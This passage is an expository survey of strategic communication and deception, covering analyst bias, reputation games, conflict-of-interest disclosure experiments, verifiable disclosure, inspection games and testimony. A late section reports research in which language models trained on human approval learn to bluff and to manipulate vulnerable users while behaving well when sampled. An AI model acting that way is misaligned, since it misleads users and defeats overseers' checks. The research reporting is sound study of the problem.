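Brokerages sort stocks into categories such as "Buy" and "Sell" rather than publishing exact values, and Morgan and Stocken show that such rankings can arise as equilibria. Evidence on real recommendations fits the idea that the distortion is concentrated in the most favorable ratings. Wang compared analysts whose employers had underwriting ties to a company with analysts whose employers had none, and found that their recommendations differed only in the "Strong Buy" category. Recommendations from the underwriters' analysts also did worse when there was more uncertainty about the company.

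Some biased analysts may believe what they write. Malmendier and Shanthikumar distinguish strategic distortion, which comes from analysts' incentives, from genuine overoptimism. An investor loses just as much money by following a sincere optimist as by following an analyst who distorts strategically. The distinction matters more for remedies, because changing analysts' pay would not reduce sincere optimism.

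### What a good record reveals

An investor might hope to learn an analyst's motives from experience. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studies someone who must decide whether to trust another person whose motives are uncertain, when only actions can demonstrate reliability. The other person benefits from building a reputation by being accurate and useful, and in some situations then benefits from taking advantage of the trust this has earned.

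In a two-round game, a listener guesses in each round which of two equally likely states holds, winning the stake if right and losing it if wrong. The stake is 10 in the first round and 100 in the second. The source knows the state and is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains whatever the listener loses. After each round the listener finds out whether the source lied. At the start, the listener thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the source is a friend.

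An enemy that lies in the first round gains only 10 in total, because the listener then ignores it. If it tells the truth first, it gives up 10 but then gains 100 by lying, for a total of 90. The enemy therefore tells the truth in the first round, just as a friend would.

How much should the listener learn from that? By Bayes's rule,

odds of a friend afterwards = odds beforehand × P(record | friend) / P(record | enemy).

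The last fraction is called the likelihood ratio. It equals 1 here because a friend and an enemy are both certain to tell the truth in the first round, so the listener still puts the probability that the source is a friend at 70 per cent. With these numbers, an enemy would tell the truth in as many as eight rounds at a stake of 10 to reach the one at 100, so the listener would learn nothing about the source's motives from those rounds.

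The listener acts reasonably here. At 70 per cent, following the advice in the last round brings an expected gain of 40, and even an enemy has given useful information in earlier rounds. Sobel's theory uses this benefit of reputation to justify long-term arrangements without binding contracts. But the enemy's honesty in the early rounds does not show what it will do in the last one.

A more suspicious listener can learn something. Suppose the listener starts with a 40 per cent probability that the source is a friend. If every enemy told the truth in the first round, that probability would still be 40 per cent when the stake rose to 100. The listener would not follow the advice, and the enemy would have given up 10 for nothing. In equilibrium, an enemy tells the truth in the first round only two times in three. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so a truthful first round raises the probability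 of a friend from 40 to 50 per cent, the level at which following the advice breaks even on average.

A source's record of honesty is evidence about its motives only to the extent that a hostile source would have behaved differently. If a friend would always tell the truth in some high-stakes case and an enemy would do so only one time in five, honesty in that case multiplies the odds that the source is a friend by five. A hundred accurate answers to questions on which an enemy would also have been honest do not change those odds, though they may show that the source knows the subject.

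In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021), people played a game like this for twenty periods, with the fifth worth more than the others. Each receiver faced the same sender throughout, who either always told the truth or had goals opposed to the receiver's. In each period the receiver stated a belief about the state and then learned whether the sender had lied. About a quarter of the time, hostile senders told the truth for four periods and lied in the fifth, and this earned them more on average than any other strategy observed. Most receivers were not especially cautious in the fifth period if the sender had not yet lied.

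These results did not match the standard equilibrium. Ettinger and Jehiel explain them better with a model in which three quarters of people reason coarsely. Here that can mean knowing how often hostile senders lie overall but not when they lie. Suppose, for illustration, that a receiver wrongly assumes that hostile senders lie at random, with a 50 per cent chance in each period. Four truths in a row would then seem sixteen times as likely from an honest sender as from a hostile one. A receiver who started at even odds would be 94 per cent sure that the sender was honest just before the most important period.

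### Changing the stakes

A jump in the stakes gives an enemy a reason to wait, so the listener could raise them gradually. In the example above, an enemy who lies at stake s gains s. An enemy who waits a round loses s and then gains the next stake, s′. Lying now is better if s′ is less than 2s. With stakes of 10, 18, 32, 57 and 100, the enemy does best to lie in the first round. The listener then loses 10 instead of 100, and can conclude that any source that tells the truth in the first round is a friend.

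This defence, known as starting small, is fragile because the listener has to stick to the schedule even when it no longer seems necessary. After one truthful round, the listener has good reason to raise the stakes straight to 100, and an enemy who expects that will wait. The calculation also assumes that the enemy loses something by telling the truth. A source that loses nothing by being honest in small matters will wait however gradually the stakes rise, because it can gain 18 next time and 100 eventually instead of 10 now.

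Starting small also requires the listener to control the stakes. In some cases that Atakan et al. (2020) consider, the listener does control them, such as when an investor decides how much to save before taking advice on where to put it. In others, the adviser controls the stakes by choosing which investments to offer. An adviser with that power could keep the stakes low until the client trusts them.

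The listener could instead hide the stakes from the source. Suppose each round has a one-in-ten chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth 10, and the source cannot tell which until afterwards. Every round is then worth 19 on average, so an enemy gains nothing by waiting and lies immediately. That first lie still has a one-in-ten chance of coming in a round worth 100. A bigger problem is that the source often knows the stakes. A surgeon knows which operations are major, and an adviser knows how much money is in the account. All these defences also depend on the listener finding out soon after each round whether the source lied.

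### Listeners who take claims literally

The listeners in the models so far work out what a source's words imply, but many real listeners do not. In Cai and Wang's experiments, for example, receivers took messages too literally even when they knew the sender's bias.

In the earlier example, an adviser wants clients to invest b more than the right share θ. Now assume that a fraction c of clients invest whatever figure they hear, while the rest know the adviser's habits and correct for them. The adviser cannot tell the two kinds apart. We also assume, for now, that the figures have no upper limit.

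If the adviser always overstates by d, sophisticated clients subtract d and invest θ, which is b too little for the adviser's taste. Credulous clients invest θ + d, which is d − b too much. A slightly higher figure would bring the sophisticated clients closer to the adviser's ideal and take the credulous ones further away. The adviser is content when the two effects balance:

c(d − b) = (1 − c)b, which gives d = b/c.

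An adviser with a bias of 5 percentage points overstates by 5 points if all clients are credulous, and gets exactly the investment it wants. It overstates by 10 points if half are credulous, and by 20 if a quarter are. As credulous clients become rarer, the adviser misleads each of them by more, because it is mainly addressing people who will discount the claim.

The sophisticated clients learn θ exactly. Without the credulous clients, they would learn only which of three broad categories it fell into. The adviser has to inflate its figure because sophisticated clients expect it to. If a quarter of clients were credulous and the adviser gave the true figure, the sophisticated clients would still subtract 20 points. Only the credulous clients end up with false beliefs, so they are the only ones deceived under Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani's definition of deception, discussed earlier.

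Those three economists proved in 2007 that a source can reveal everything in this way even when it has only a weak reason not to lie, as *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) recounts. Credulous listeners create such a reason because they overreact to a big lie. Other reasons include penalties, the effort of falsifying accounts and a dislike of lying. The proof requires that claims can rise without limit. Kartik's paper deals with the more realistic case where claims have an upper limit. For example, an adviser cannot recommend investing more than 100 per cent of a client's savings. Sources with low values still reveal them exactly through inflated claims, but those with high values crowd together at the top of the scale. As the reasons not to lie weaken, more sources crowd together there and claims become more extreme.

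Credulity also matters when the two sides' interests are directly opposed. In the guessing game from the previous section, where the source wins only when the listener is wrong, cheap talk conveyed nothing. But if more than half of listeners believe whatever they hear and the source cannot tell who they are, it does best to lie every time. The believers then always lose, while sophisticated listeners always win by doing the opposite of what they hear. If fewer than half are believers, a source that lied more often than not would lose more to the sophisticated listeners than it gained from the believers, so its messages again convey nothing. In his study of announced intentions, Vincent Crawford uses players of limited rationality to explain how lies told through cheap talk can work between opponents.

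### Disclosing the conflict of interest

When listeners do not know a source's motives, the obvious remedy is to disclose them. In the example where 80 per cent of analysts are honest, truthfully labelling every biased analyst would solve the problem completely, because the investor would ignore the labelled analysts and believe the others. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, call the ubiquity of disclosure the "one striking constant" in policy on conflicts of interest.

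Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this remedy and found that it could backfire. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same main title, also gives the details. The subjects were 147 Carnegie Mellon undergraduates. Some, the "estimators", guessed how much money was in each of six jars of coins, which they saw for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The others, the "advisers", examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read.

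Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. In one condition advisers did too, and a note disclosed this to the estimator. In the other two, advisers earned more the further the estimator's guess was above the true value. In one of these, a note in large bold type under the suggestion disclosed this. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Suggestion minus adviser's own estimate | Estimator's average guess | Estimator's average error | Estimator's pay per round |
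|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, disclosed | $16.48 | $0.82 | $14.21 | $5.25 | $1.64 |
| High guess, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 | $16.81 | $5.14 | $1.59 |
| High guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $7.10 | $18.14 | $6.69 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Their suggestions rose by $4, but the gap between those suggestions and the estimators' guesses widened by only about $2.50. The increase in the estimators' error was statistically significant (p < 0.01), while the fall in their pay narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent threshold (p = 0.052). Feedback on the true values in the last three rounds did not seem to help the estimators, but three rounds gave them little time to learn.

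People tended to underestimate the value of the jars, so moderate exaggeration brought the advice closer to the truth. In the raw figures, estimators whose advisers had an undisclosed conflict of interest therefore did almost as well as those whose advisers had none. With disclosure, the average guess was within two cents of the true average, but individual guesses were further off. Cain tried to correct for the underestimation by recalculating the results as if each jar were worth what unbiased advisers had thought it was worth. On that basis, estimators earned $2.42 with aligned incentives, $1.89 with a hidden conflict and $1.42 with a disclosed one, and the effect of disclosure was significant.

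A second experiment avoided the problem by using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, about which the 261 participants had much better information. Each adviser worked with the same estimator throughout, and those who disclosed a conflict did so in their own handwriting. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000 and those with a disclosed one $255,000. This time disclosure led estimators to discount the advice significantly, but Cain found that its effects on payoffs were similar to those in the first experiment.

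Cain suggests two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after a warning. They may raise their figures because they expect the listener to discount them, or the warning may make them feel entitled to exaggerate, as a poker player feels entitled to bluff. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) later examines both mechanisms, under the names strategic exaggeration and moral licensing.

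Listeners also have trouble ignoring a number once they have heard it. In an experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some read a warning that the figure came from someone trying to make them answer too high, or too low. Their answers still moved towards the figure, and the warnings had no significant effect. Outside the laboratory, a disclosure might even increase trust. A patient whose doctor mentions research funding from a drug's manufacturer may take this as a sign of openness or expertise. Disclosure might also pressure a listener who feels awkward refusing to help the adviser earn their fee.

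The estimators in the coin experiment had little choice but to use the advice, and the advisers faced no penalty for misleading them. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, changed both conditions. They paired 202 students as investors and advisers. Each investor had 100 points and could put any number of them into an asset. The invested points doubled if the investor guessed a hidden number to within 10 and halved otherwise. The investor knew only that the number was between 1 and 100, while the adviser knew it was between 26 and 50. The adviser earned a bonus of 40 per cent of the investor's guess, but only if the investor put something into the asset. In some sessions, an investor who lost could pay 10 points to have the adviser fined 25 points for advice that was more than 10 away from the hidden number.

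| | Average bias in the advice | Investor's average error | Investor's average earnings in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure, no fines | 20 | 22 | 93 |
| No disclosure, fines possible | 20 | 23 | 102 |
| Disclosure, no fines | 15 | 22 | 112 |
| Disclosure, fines possible | 10 | 14 | 134 |

Unlike in the coin experiment, disclosure on its own did not make the advice worse. It did not clearly improve the advice either, because the difference between 20 and 15 was not significant. Church and Kuang argue that disclosure did no harm because investors were free not to invest. Without fines, 22 per cent of investors put nothing into the asset when they knew about the conflict of interest, while all of them invested when they did not know. An adviser who looked biased could therefore lose the whole bonus.

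Only the combination of disclosure and possible fines clearly reduced bias and improved the investors' guesses. The money at stake does not easily explain this. Only 15 per cent of investors in that condition chose to impose a fine if they lost, so even an adviser certain to be wrong could expect to lose less than 4 points. Advisers may have overestimated the risk, or disliked being punished. In the experiment, a fine also followed automatically from bad advice, whereas a real client often cannot tell whether the adviser was biased or unlucky.

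The investors did not become much better at discounting the advice. Their guesses had a correlation of 0.86 with it, and Church and Kuang call their adjustment "woefully inadequate" in all four conditions. The improvement came from what the advisers wrote. The most useful point of agreement with the coin experiment is probably that disclosure works or fails largely through its effect on the source, because listeners correct too little either way.

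Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used the coin-jar task again, with advisers who had reputations to protect. They agree that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, but add that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of the more encouraging experiments, arguing that disclosure works best in laboratories that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. A doctor with a conflict of interest may be giving honest, slightly biased or very bad advice, and the disclosure is the same in each case.

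Robertson found that this ambiguity can harm laypeople. In most cases the adviser has a conflict but the advice is not biased, and disclosure may then hurt laypeople by leading them to discount good advice. Disclosure may help when the adviser knows little more than the layperson and do harm when the adviser knows much more, which makes sense if a listener who rejects an expert's advice has only their own poor guess to fall back on. Robertson's most important result is that disclosure improves laypeople's performance when unbiased advisers are also available. A client who learns of a conflict can then go to someone else instead of working out how much to discount the advice.

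## Checking the claim: proof, inspection and penalties

A client who knows an adviser's motives still has to guess how much to discount the advice. Checking the claim itself avoids that guess, and if the proof is perfect, the adviser's motives hardly matter.

### Proof that nobody can forge

Suppose every owner of a used car has a mechanic's report that values it at $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 or $5,000, all equally likely. Owners can show the report or hide it, but they can't alter it. Buyers pay what they think the car is worth on average.

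If no owner showed the report, buyers would pay $3,000, so owners of $4,000 and $5,000 cars would do better to show theirs. The cars without a report would then be worth $2,000 on average, so the owner of a $3,000 car would show one too. That would lower the average to $1,500, and the owner of a $2,000 car would do the same. In the end, buyers correctly assume that a car without a report is worth $1,000. Economists call this unravelling.

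*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a general version. A salesman on commission has several pieces of data about a product. He may conceal any of them and be as vague as he likes, but whatever he says must be true. In every equilibrium where the buyer responds sensibly to whatever the salesman reports, the buyer learns everything that matters to the purchase.

The salesman can always show all his data, so he will do something else only if it leaves the buyer's estimate at least as high as the full truth would. A rational buyer's estimates are correct on average, so if they are never too low, they can never be too high either. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman, who was writing about warranties, with essentially the same argument.

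This salesman wants the buyer to think as highly of the product as possible, whatever its quality. A bias that large would make cheap talk worthless, but when he can prove his claims, only the direction of the bias matters, because the buyer can use it to interpret what he leaves out. If he says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer can infer that it does not exceed the standard by much.

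Milgrom points out that this assumes the buyer can, in effect, verify not only each fact but also the statement "I have reported everything I know". He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Similarly, a sensible reader who sees only three of a candidate's ten references isn't fooled on average, but cannot tell a candidate with ten good references from one with three.

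### Why silence can still pay

Unravelling fails if some sources have no evidence to show. Suppose one car owner in five never had the car inspected, and buyers cannot tell which owners these are. Owners of $1,000 and $2,000 cars now hide their reports, and buyers pay about $2,080 for a car without one. The owner of a $1,000 car gains about $1,080 by hiding the report. Owners who have no report lose about $920 on average, since the average value of their cars is $3,000. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose product tests are occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces good results and hides bad ones, and some information always remains hidden in equilibrium.

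The cost of proof can also keep owners silent. Suppose car values are spread evenly from zero upwards and a credible report costs $500. Let t be the value of a car whose owner is indifferent between buying the report and staying silent. Buyers value undocumented cars at t/2, the average for cars worth less than t, so t − 500 = t/2 and t is $1,000. Owners of cars worth less than $1,000, twice the cost of proof, stay silent. Buyers still estimate the average value of these cars correctly, but cannot distinguish a car worth $900 from a worthless one.

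Both explanations assume that buyers interpret silence correctly. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do. In their simple game, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about what had been withheld, at least without repeated feedback. Senders who withheld more expected different reactions from receivers than other senders did, and their expectations were accurate on average.

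A few credulous listeners may not stop the unravelling, but many will. Suppose three buyers in five think that a car without a report is an average car, worth $3,000, while the others reason correctly. If the owners of $1,000 and $2,000 cars hide their reports, the careful buyers pay $1,500 and an undocumented car sells for $2,400 on average. Neither of these owners gains by showing a report, but the owner of a $3,000 car still does. The credulous buyers overpay by $1,500 on average, though nobody has told them anything false.

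Jin and colleagues' qualification about feedback matters because people often get no feedback outside the laboratory. Someone who eats at a restaurant that doesn't display its hygiene score may never learn the score. A column on VoxEU argues that policymakers should help customers understand what it means when a business doesn't disclose information. Requiring disclosure would be more direct, provided someone can tell who has information to disclose.

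### When a check costs something

Many claims come without proof, and the listener has to spend resources to check them. Suppose a check uses resources worth c and always reveals the truth in time. An unchecked lie leaves the listener worse off by L. Compared with telling the truth, the source gains g from an unchecked lie and loses F from a lie that the listener catches. Economists call this an inspection game.

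As in Madarász's example in the first section, the source would lie if the listener never checked, but if the listener always checked, the lies would soon stop and there would be no reason to keep checking. In equilibrium, both sides therefore randomize, the source over whether to lie and the listener over whether to check.

Let p be the share of claims that are lies, and r the probability of a check. The listener is willing to randomize only if the expected loss from trusting a claim equals the cost of checking it:

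pL = c, so p = c/L.

The source is willing to randomize only if the expected gain from lying equals the expected penalty:

(1 − r)g = rF, so r = g/(g + F).

If c = 5, L = 100, g = 20 and F = 80, then 5 per cent of claims are lies and the listener checks 20 per cent of claims. The table shows what happens when one of these numbers changes.

| | Claims that are lies | Claims checked | Claims that are lies and go unchecked | Listener's average cost per claim |
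|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 5% | 20% | 4% | 5 |
| Check costs 1 instead of 5 | 1% | 20% | 0.8% | 1 |
| Penalty is 180 instead of 80 | 5% | 10% | 4.5% | 5 |
| Penalty of 80 goes to the listener | 2.8% | 20% | 2.2% | 2.8 |

Sources lie less when their claims are easier to check. A heavier penalty for lying leaves the lying rate unchanged but makes listeners check less, because they expect sources to be afraid, so more lies go unchecked. The lying rate has to be the one at which the listener is no better or worse off checking than not checking, and a penalty on the source doesn't affect that comparison unless the listener receives it as compensation. In that case, a heavier penalty does reduce lying, because the listener gains more by catching a liar.

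The result depends on the listener deciding separately for each claim whether to check it. A listener who could commit to checking 21 per cent of claims would make lying unprofitable, and would pay about 1 per claim instead of 5. With a penalty of 180, checking 11 per cent would be enough. Heavier penalties therefore help a tax authority with a fixed audit quota much more than a customer who checks only when suspicious. However, a quota is hard to keep to when the checks no longer find anything.

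The model also assumes that both sides know all four numbers, that the source cannot predict which claims the listener will check, and that enough sources have a reason to lie. When few sources have a reason to lie, checking may not be worthwhile. With the original numbers, if only 3 per cent of claims come from such sources, the listener does best never to check, so all of those sources lie.

*Cheap Talk with Costly Verification* (Shaver, 2025) studies a case with no outside penalty. For example, a politician wants the highest possible opinion from voters. A voter can look up whether the politician's excuse for a failed policy is true, but this does not reveal how far the politician was to blame. The politician doesn't know how much effort the check will take the voter. In any equilibrium where messages influence the listener, sources in bad states lie by imitating sources in good states,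 who tell the truth.

Shaver finds that, with three equally likely states, the source keeps lying in the worst state even as the highest possible cost of a check approaches zero and the listener checks almost every time. If the source lies only in that state, getting caught reveals only what honesty would have revealed, so it has nothing to lose. In terms of the inspection game, F is zero, so r would have to be 1 to deter lying.

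Checking can deter a source in the middle state from lying even without a fine, because a listener who catches it lying may mistake it for the worst kind of source.

### Proof of part of the story

A listener can often check some of what a source claims but not all of it. An employer, for example, may have time to test only one of a candidate's skills and must take the candidate's word on the rest. In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020) studied this situation in a laboratory experiment. Each sender had two scores, each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver did better by accepting the sender if the scores totalled at least 11 and rejecting otherwise, while the sender always wanted to be accepted. The sender made a claim about both scores, and the receiver then saw one of them.

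A receiver who rejected everybody would be right 56 per cent of the time. The best rule that an equilibrium can support is to accept a sender who has at least one score of 7 or more. The receiver is then right in 66 of the 81 possible cases, or 81 per cent. The rule wrongly accepts a sender with scores of 9 and 1, for example, and wrongly rejects one with 6 and 6.

In one version of the experiment, senders chose which score to reveal. They usually revealed the higher one and exaggerated the other. In the other version, the receiver chose which score to check, and senders again usually inflated their weaker score. Receivers did not choose reliably, so they saw the stronger score less often. Although receivers earned less than the best rule would have given them, they earned about the same in both versions, so letting the source choose what to prove did not seem to hurt them. Receivers are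 at risk when they treat a proven claim as evidence for the unproven one.

A source that cannot misreport its findings can still decide what to find out. In Escudé (2024), *Covert Learning and Disclosure*, neither the source nor the listener initially knows whether a state is high or low. The source privately chooses what to learn, at no cost, and then reports under limits on what it can misrepresent. It is never worse off when the listener thinks the high state is more likely. If the source can prove something more favourable than what the listener already believes, the listener ends up knowing everything the source has learned, though the source may have chosen to learn little.

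Suppose a product has a one-in-three chance of being safe, and a regulator approves it if it is at least 50 per cent likely to be safe. If the company had to find out whether the product was safe and report the answer, it would get approval a third of the time. Suppose the company instead commissions a test that all safe products and half of unsafe products pass. Half of the products that pass are safe, so the regulator approves them, and approvals rise to two thirds. The company has hidden nothing and knows no more than the regulator. Yet the regulator is right two thirds of the time, as often as if it had rejected every product without a test.

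Making more findings verifiable does not solve this problem. Escudé shows that once the source can prove something better than the listener's starting belief, additional verifiability of the right kind helps the source, because it can then prove exactly the mediocre result it set out to get. The listener does best when the source can prove only conclusive good news. The company in the example then has a reason to find out for certain whether the product is safe. A listener may be able to create a similar incentive by giving no credit for ambiguous tests, provided it can stick to that policy when an ambiguous result makes the product look worth approving.

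### Evasion in place of lying

Checking whether statements are true does little to prevent evasion. A manager who knows that the board has already refused an employee's promotion could say that the board is considering it favourably, but a record of the meeting would disprove this. The manager could instead say "promotions will be discussed at the next board meeting", which is true but omits that this employee's promotion will not be among them.

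*Deceptive Communication* uses this example. Its main finding, discussed earlier, is that people prefer evasion to direct lies, and its three experiments, with 3,615 participants, also help explain why. The state was either Red or Blue, and the sender always earned more if the receiver chose Red. When the state was Blue, each sender could either tell the truth or send one kind of deceptive message, which was a direct lie, a claim not to know, a partial truth or silence, depending on the group. Giving each sender only one way to deceive made it possible to compare how reluctant people were to use each.

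Direct lies were significantly rarer than partial truths and silence. Senders chose evasion even though, if anything, they expected direct lies to be more persuasive, and they were right. Part of their reason was deniability, since a receiver could not be sure that an evasive sender knew the truth. When senders knew that the receiver would later learn what they had done, the difference shrank, though partial truths remained significantly more common than direct lies.

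Partial truths also persuaded receivers more than silence or claims of ignorance did. Receivers thought senders were about equally likely to deceive in every version, but still seemed to take messages at face value. If this carries over to other settings, a penalty that applies only to false statements could lead many sources to deceive with partial truths instead, which would be almost as persuasive and much harder to prove deceptive.

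### Penalties for false statements

A penalty can make lying expensive without making it impossible. In Kartik's model, the cost of a false claim rises faster and faster as the claim moves away from the truth. A simple version shows what this does. The source gains 1 for each unit by which it raises the listener's estimate of θ, and claiming m costs it (k/2)(m − θ)², where k is the weight of the penalty. If the source always exaggerates by d, the listener subtracts d and learns θ. The source stops where a little more exaggeration would cost as much as it gains:

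kd = 1, so d = 1/k.

Halving the penalty doubles both the exaggeration and the source's average loss, which is 1/(2k). The source bears this loss even though the listener expects the exaggeration and isn't fooled. A heavier penalty therefore makes the source better off.

This version has no upper limit on claims. Kartik shows that with a limit, the crowding at the top of the scale mentioned earlier never disappears completely, but communication approaches plain truth-telling as the penalty grows. He also extends the model to allow vague claims and silence, which links the two extremes of communication. When interests differ widely, a penalty high enough to prevent lying leads to unravelling, while the listener learns nothing if there is no penalty.

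### Penalties for false beliefs

Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, argue against making the penalty for false statements as heavy as possible, because language is imperfect. A job candidate's grades, for example, may overstate or understate what the candidate can do. A candidate who faces severe penalties for any departure from the record will report the grades even when they mislead the employer.

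In their model, the source knows something about θ, and it also knows an error x in the official language, so that the literally true report differs from what the source knows by x. The source wants the listener's estimate of θ to be high. It pays one penalty, with weight k, for the squared distance between its report and the literally true one. It pays another, with weight e, for the squared distance between the listener's resulting estimate and the source's own. (This measures deception against what the source believes, while Sobel compares the messages it could have sent.)

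The next table applies their formulas to a case where the source knows θ exactly, θ and x each have variance 1, and x has mean zero.

| Weight on false statements k | Weight on false beliefs e | Average exaggeration | Listener's uncertainty that remains | Source's expected penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.13 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 28% | 0.38 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 1% | 0.86 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.05 | 48% | 0.26 |
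| 0.1 | 1 | 9.10 | 1% | 4.18 |

If the source is penalized only for false statements, it passes on the whole error in the language, and the listener is still half as uncertain as at the start. A heavier penalty would reduce the exaggeration but give the listener no more information. Adding a penalty for leaving the listener with false beliefs gives the source a reason to correct the error, so a candidate whose grades understate their ability will claim more than the grades support.

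The penalty for false beliefs also increases exaggeration. It makes reports more informative, so the listener responds more strongly to them and the source gains more from each unit of exaggeration. The listener subtracts the average exaggeration, so that exaggeration creates no false belief and the penalty doesn't apply to it. In the extreme case, shown in the last row, lying harms the source only slightly. The source then tells the listener almost everything, but exaggerates so much that it does itself great harm. Bertomeu and Cheynel note that a source in this position would probably refuse to communicate if it could.

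They find that the listener learns nearly everything, at the lowest cost to the source, when the penalty for false beliefs is very heavy and the penalty for false statements is moderate. In the case in the table, the best weight k approaches 1 as e grows. Adding a penalty for statements that are both false and misleading can reduce the source's costs almost to zero.

The law already uses both kinds of penalty. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can punish a company for a material misstatement without showing that any investor relied on it, whereas the damages investors win in court typically depend on the loss the misstatement caused. The penalty for false statements is worth keeping partly because it is easier to apply. An enforcer can compare a statement with the record, but to punish a false belief it must establish what the source knew and what the listener concluded. The theory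 also covers only equilibria in which reports and beliefs are linear, and it assumes no limit on what the source can claim. I therefore read its result as a reason to tolerate harmless inaccuracy, not as a formula for setting fines.

Eilat and Neeman (2023), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, use another measure of deception: the difference between the belief the source creates and the belief the listener would hold in that state if the source behaved as expected. Their example has the same odds as the product-safety case: the good state has a probability of one third, and the listener acts if she thinks it is at least 50 per cent likely. If deception costs the source nothing, its words convey nothing and the listener never acts. If the cost equals the distortion in the listener's belief, the source can credibly reveal the state, because a cost of 1 offsets the gain of 1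 from deceiving the listener.

If the penalty for deception is infinite, the source can do better for itself by establishing a pattern of sending the favourable message in every good state and half of the bad ones. The listener can trust the source never to depart from that pattern, so it acts two thirds of the time, as the regulator did, and again gains nothing from the message. A strong commitment to meeting the listener's expectations therefore helps the listener only if those expectations are demanding enough.

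### When approval takes the place of a check

So far, the source's goals have been fixed, but many sources learn from how listeners respond. A columnist notices which articles readers praise, and developers train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. Listeners tend to approve of true answers when they can check them, but otherwise they approve of answers that seem true, and the source learns to produce those. A verification gap can therefore create goal divergence in a source that initially had no reason to mislead anyone.

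Suppose a source can answer 70 questions out of 100 correctly. Raters approve of any confident answer unless they check it and find it wrong, and they never approve of "I don't know". If the source admits its ignorance on the other 30 questions, it gets 70 approvals. If it bluffs on them and raters check one answer in five, it gets 94. A less accurate source that knows only 60 answers and bluffs on the other 40 gets 92. Training that rewards approval would favour either bluffer over the honest source.

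More checking reduces the advantage of bluffing but doesn't remove it unless raters check everything, because they penalize a caught bluff no more than an admission of ignorance. If each caught bluff cancelled four approvals, bluffing would have no advantage once raters checked more than one answer in five. This threshold is the same g/(g + F) as in the inspection game, with g = 1 and F = 4.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reports evidence of this effect. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Human subjects had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's computer program or its answer to a question about a text was correct. After training, the models convinced the subjects more often but were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that subjects accepted rose by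 about 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The time limit made checking harder, so people with more time might have caught more of the errors.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would therefore see mostly good behaviour. Further safety training, and using other models to filter out bad answers, helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler.

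## Judging a source whose claims cannot be checked

A patient who cannot check a diagnosis may still be able to judge the doctor. The doctor's qualifications, manner and financial interests are evidence of a kind, and a patient with nothing better has to decide how much trust they justify. Philosophers disagree about whether a listener needs any such evidence before believing someone. In psychologists' tests, most people are only slightly better than chance at telling liars from honest speakers.

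### Is trust the default?

David Hume argued in 1748 that people are justified in believing testimony only because experience shows that reports usually match the facts. On this view, a listener should trust a witness the way they would trust a thermometer, after its readings have proved accurate. Thomas Reid held in 1764 that people are naturally inclined to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that someone who examined every statement before believing it would believe almost nothing.

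Among modern philosophers, C. A. J. Coady defends a position like Reid's, partly because nobody has enough first-hand evidence to establish that testimony in general is reliable. He counts testimony as a basic source of justified belief, alongside perception and memory. Tyler Burge similarly holds that people may accept what others present to them as true "unless there are stronger reasons not to do so". Elizabeth Fricker sides with Hume. She thinks listeners can and should get independent evidence that a speaker is trustworthy, and should defer to an expert only if they have good grounds to trust the expert's sincerity.

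In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) doubts that the evidence is as scarce as Coady thinks. A young child who hears an adult talk about a cat can usually see both the cat and the adult looking at it, and so learns early that people tend to know what they are talking about. But this experience is weaker evidence of whether adults are honest when the child cannot see the cat.

Guerrero's *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts* considers cases where one side knows far more than the other, both know this, and their interests differ enough to give the listener some reason for doubt. Doctors, lawyers, mechanics and politicians often speak in such circumstances. A listener who knows about the conflict of interest needs further evidence whether or not there is a default right to believe what others say, because any such right gives way to reasons for doubt.

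When a listener cannot tell whether the speaker has anything to gain, Coady and Burge hold that the absence of a warning sign is enough to justify belief, while Fricker would still want positive evidence. Guerrero sides with Fricker. He suspects that most beliefs people hold on someone's word alone come from strategic settings, though he concedes that nobody has the data to settle this.

He also argues that bare testimony in such settings does not give the listener knowledge, even when it is true. Many philosophers think a person knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. An investor who trusts an honest analyst would have trusted a biased one just as readily, so the investor is right partly by luck.

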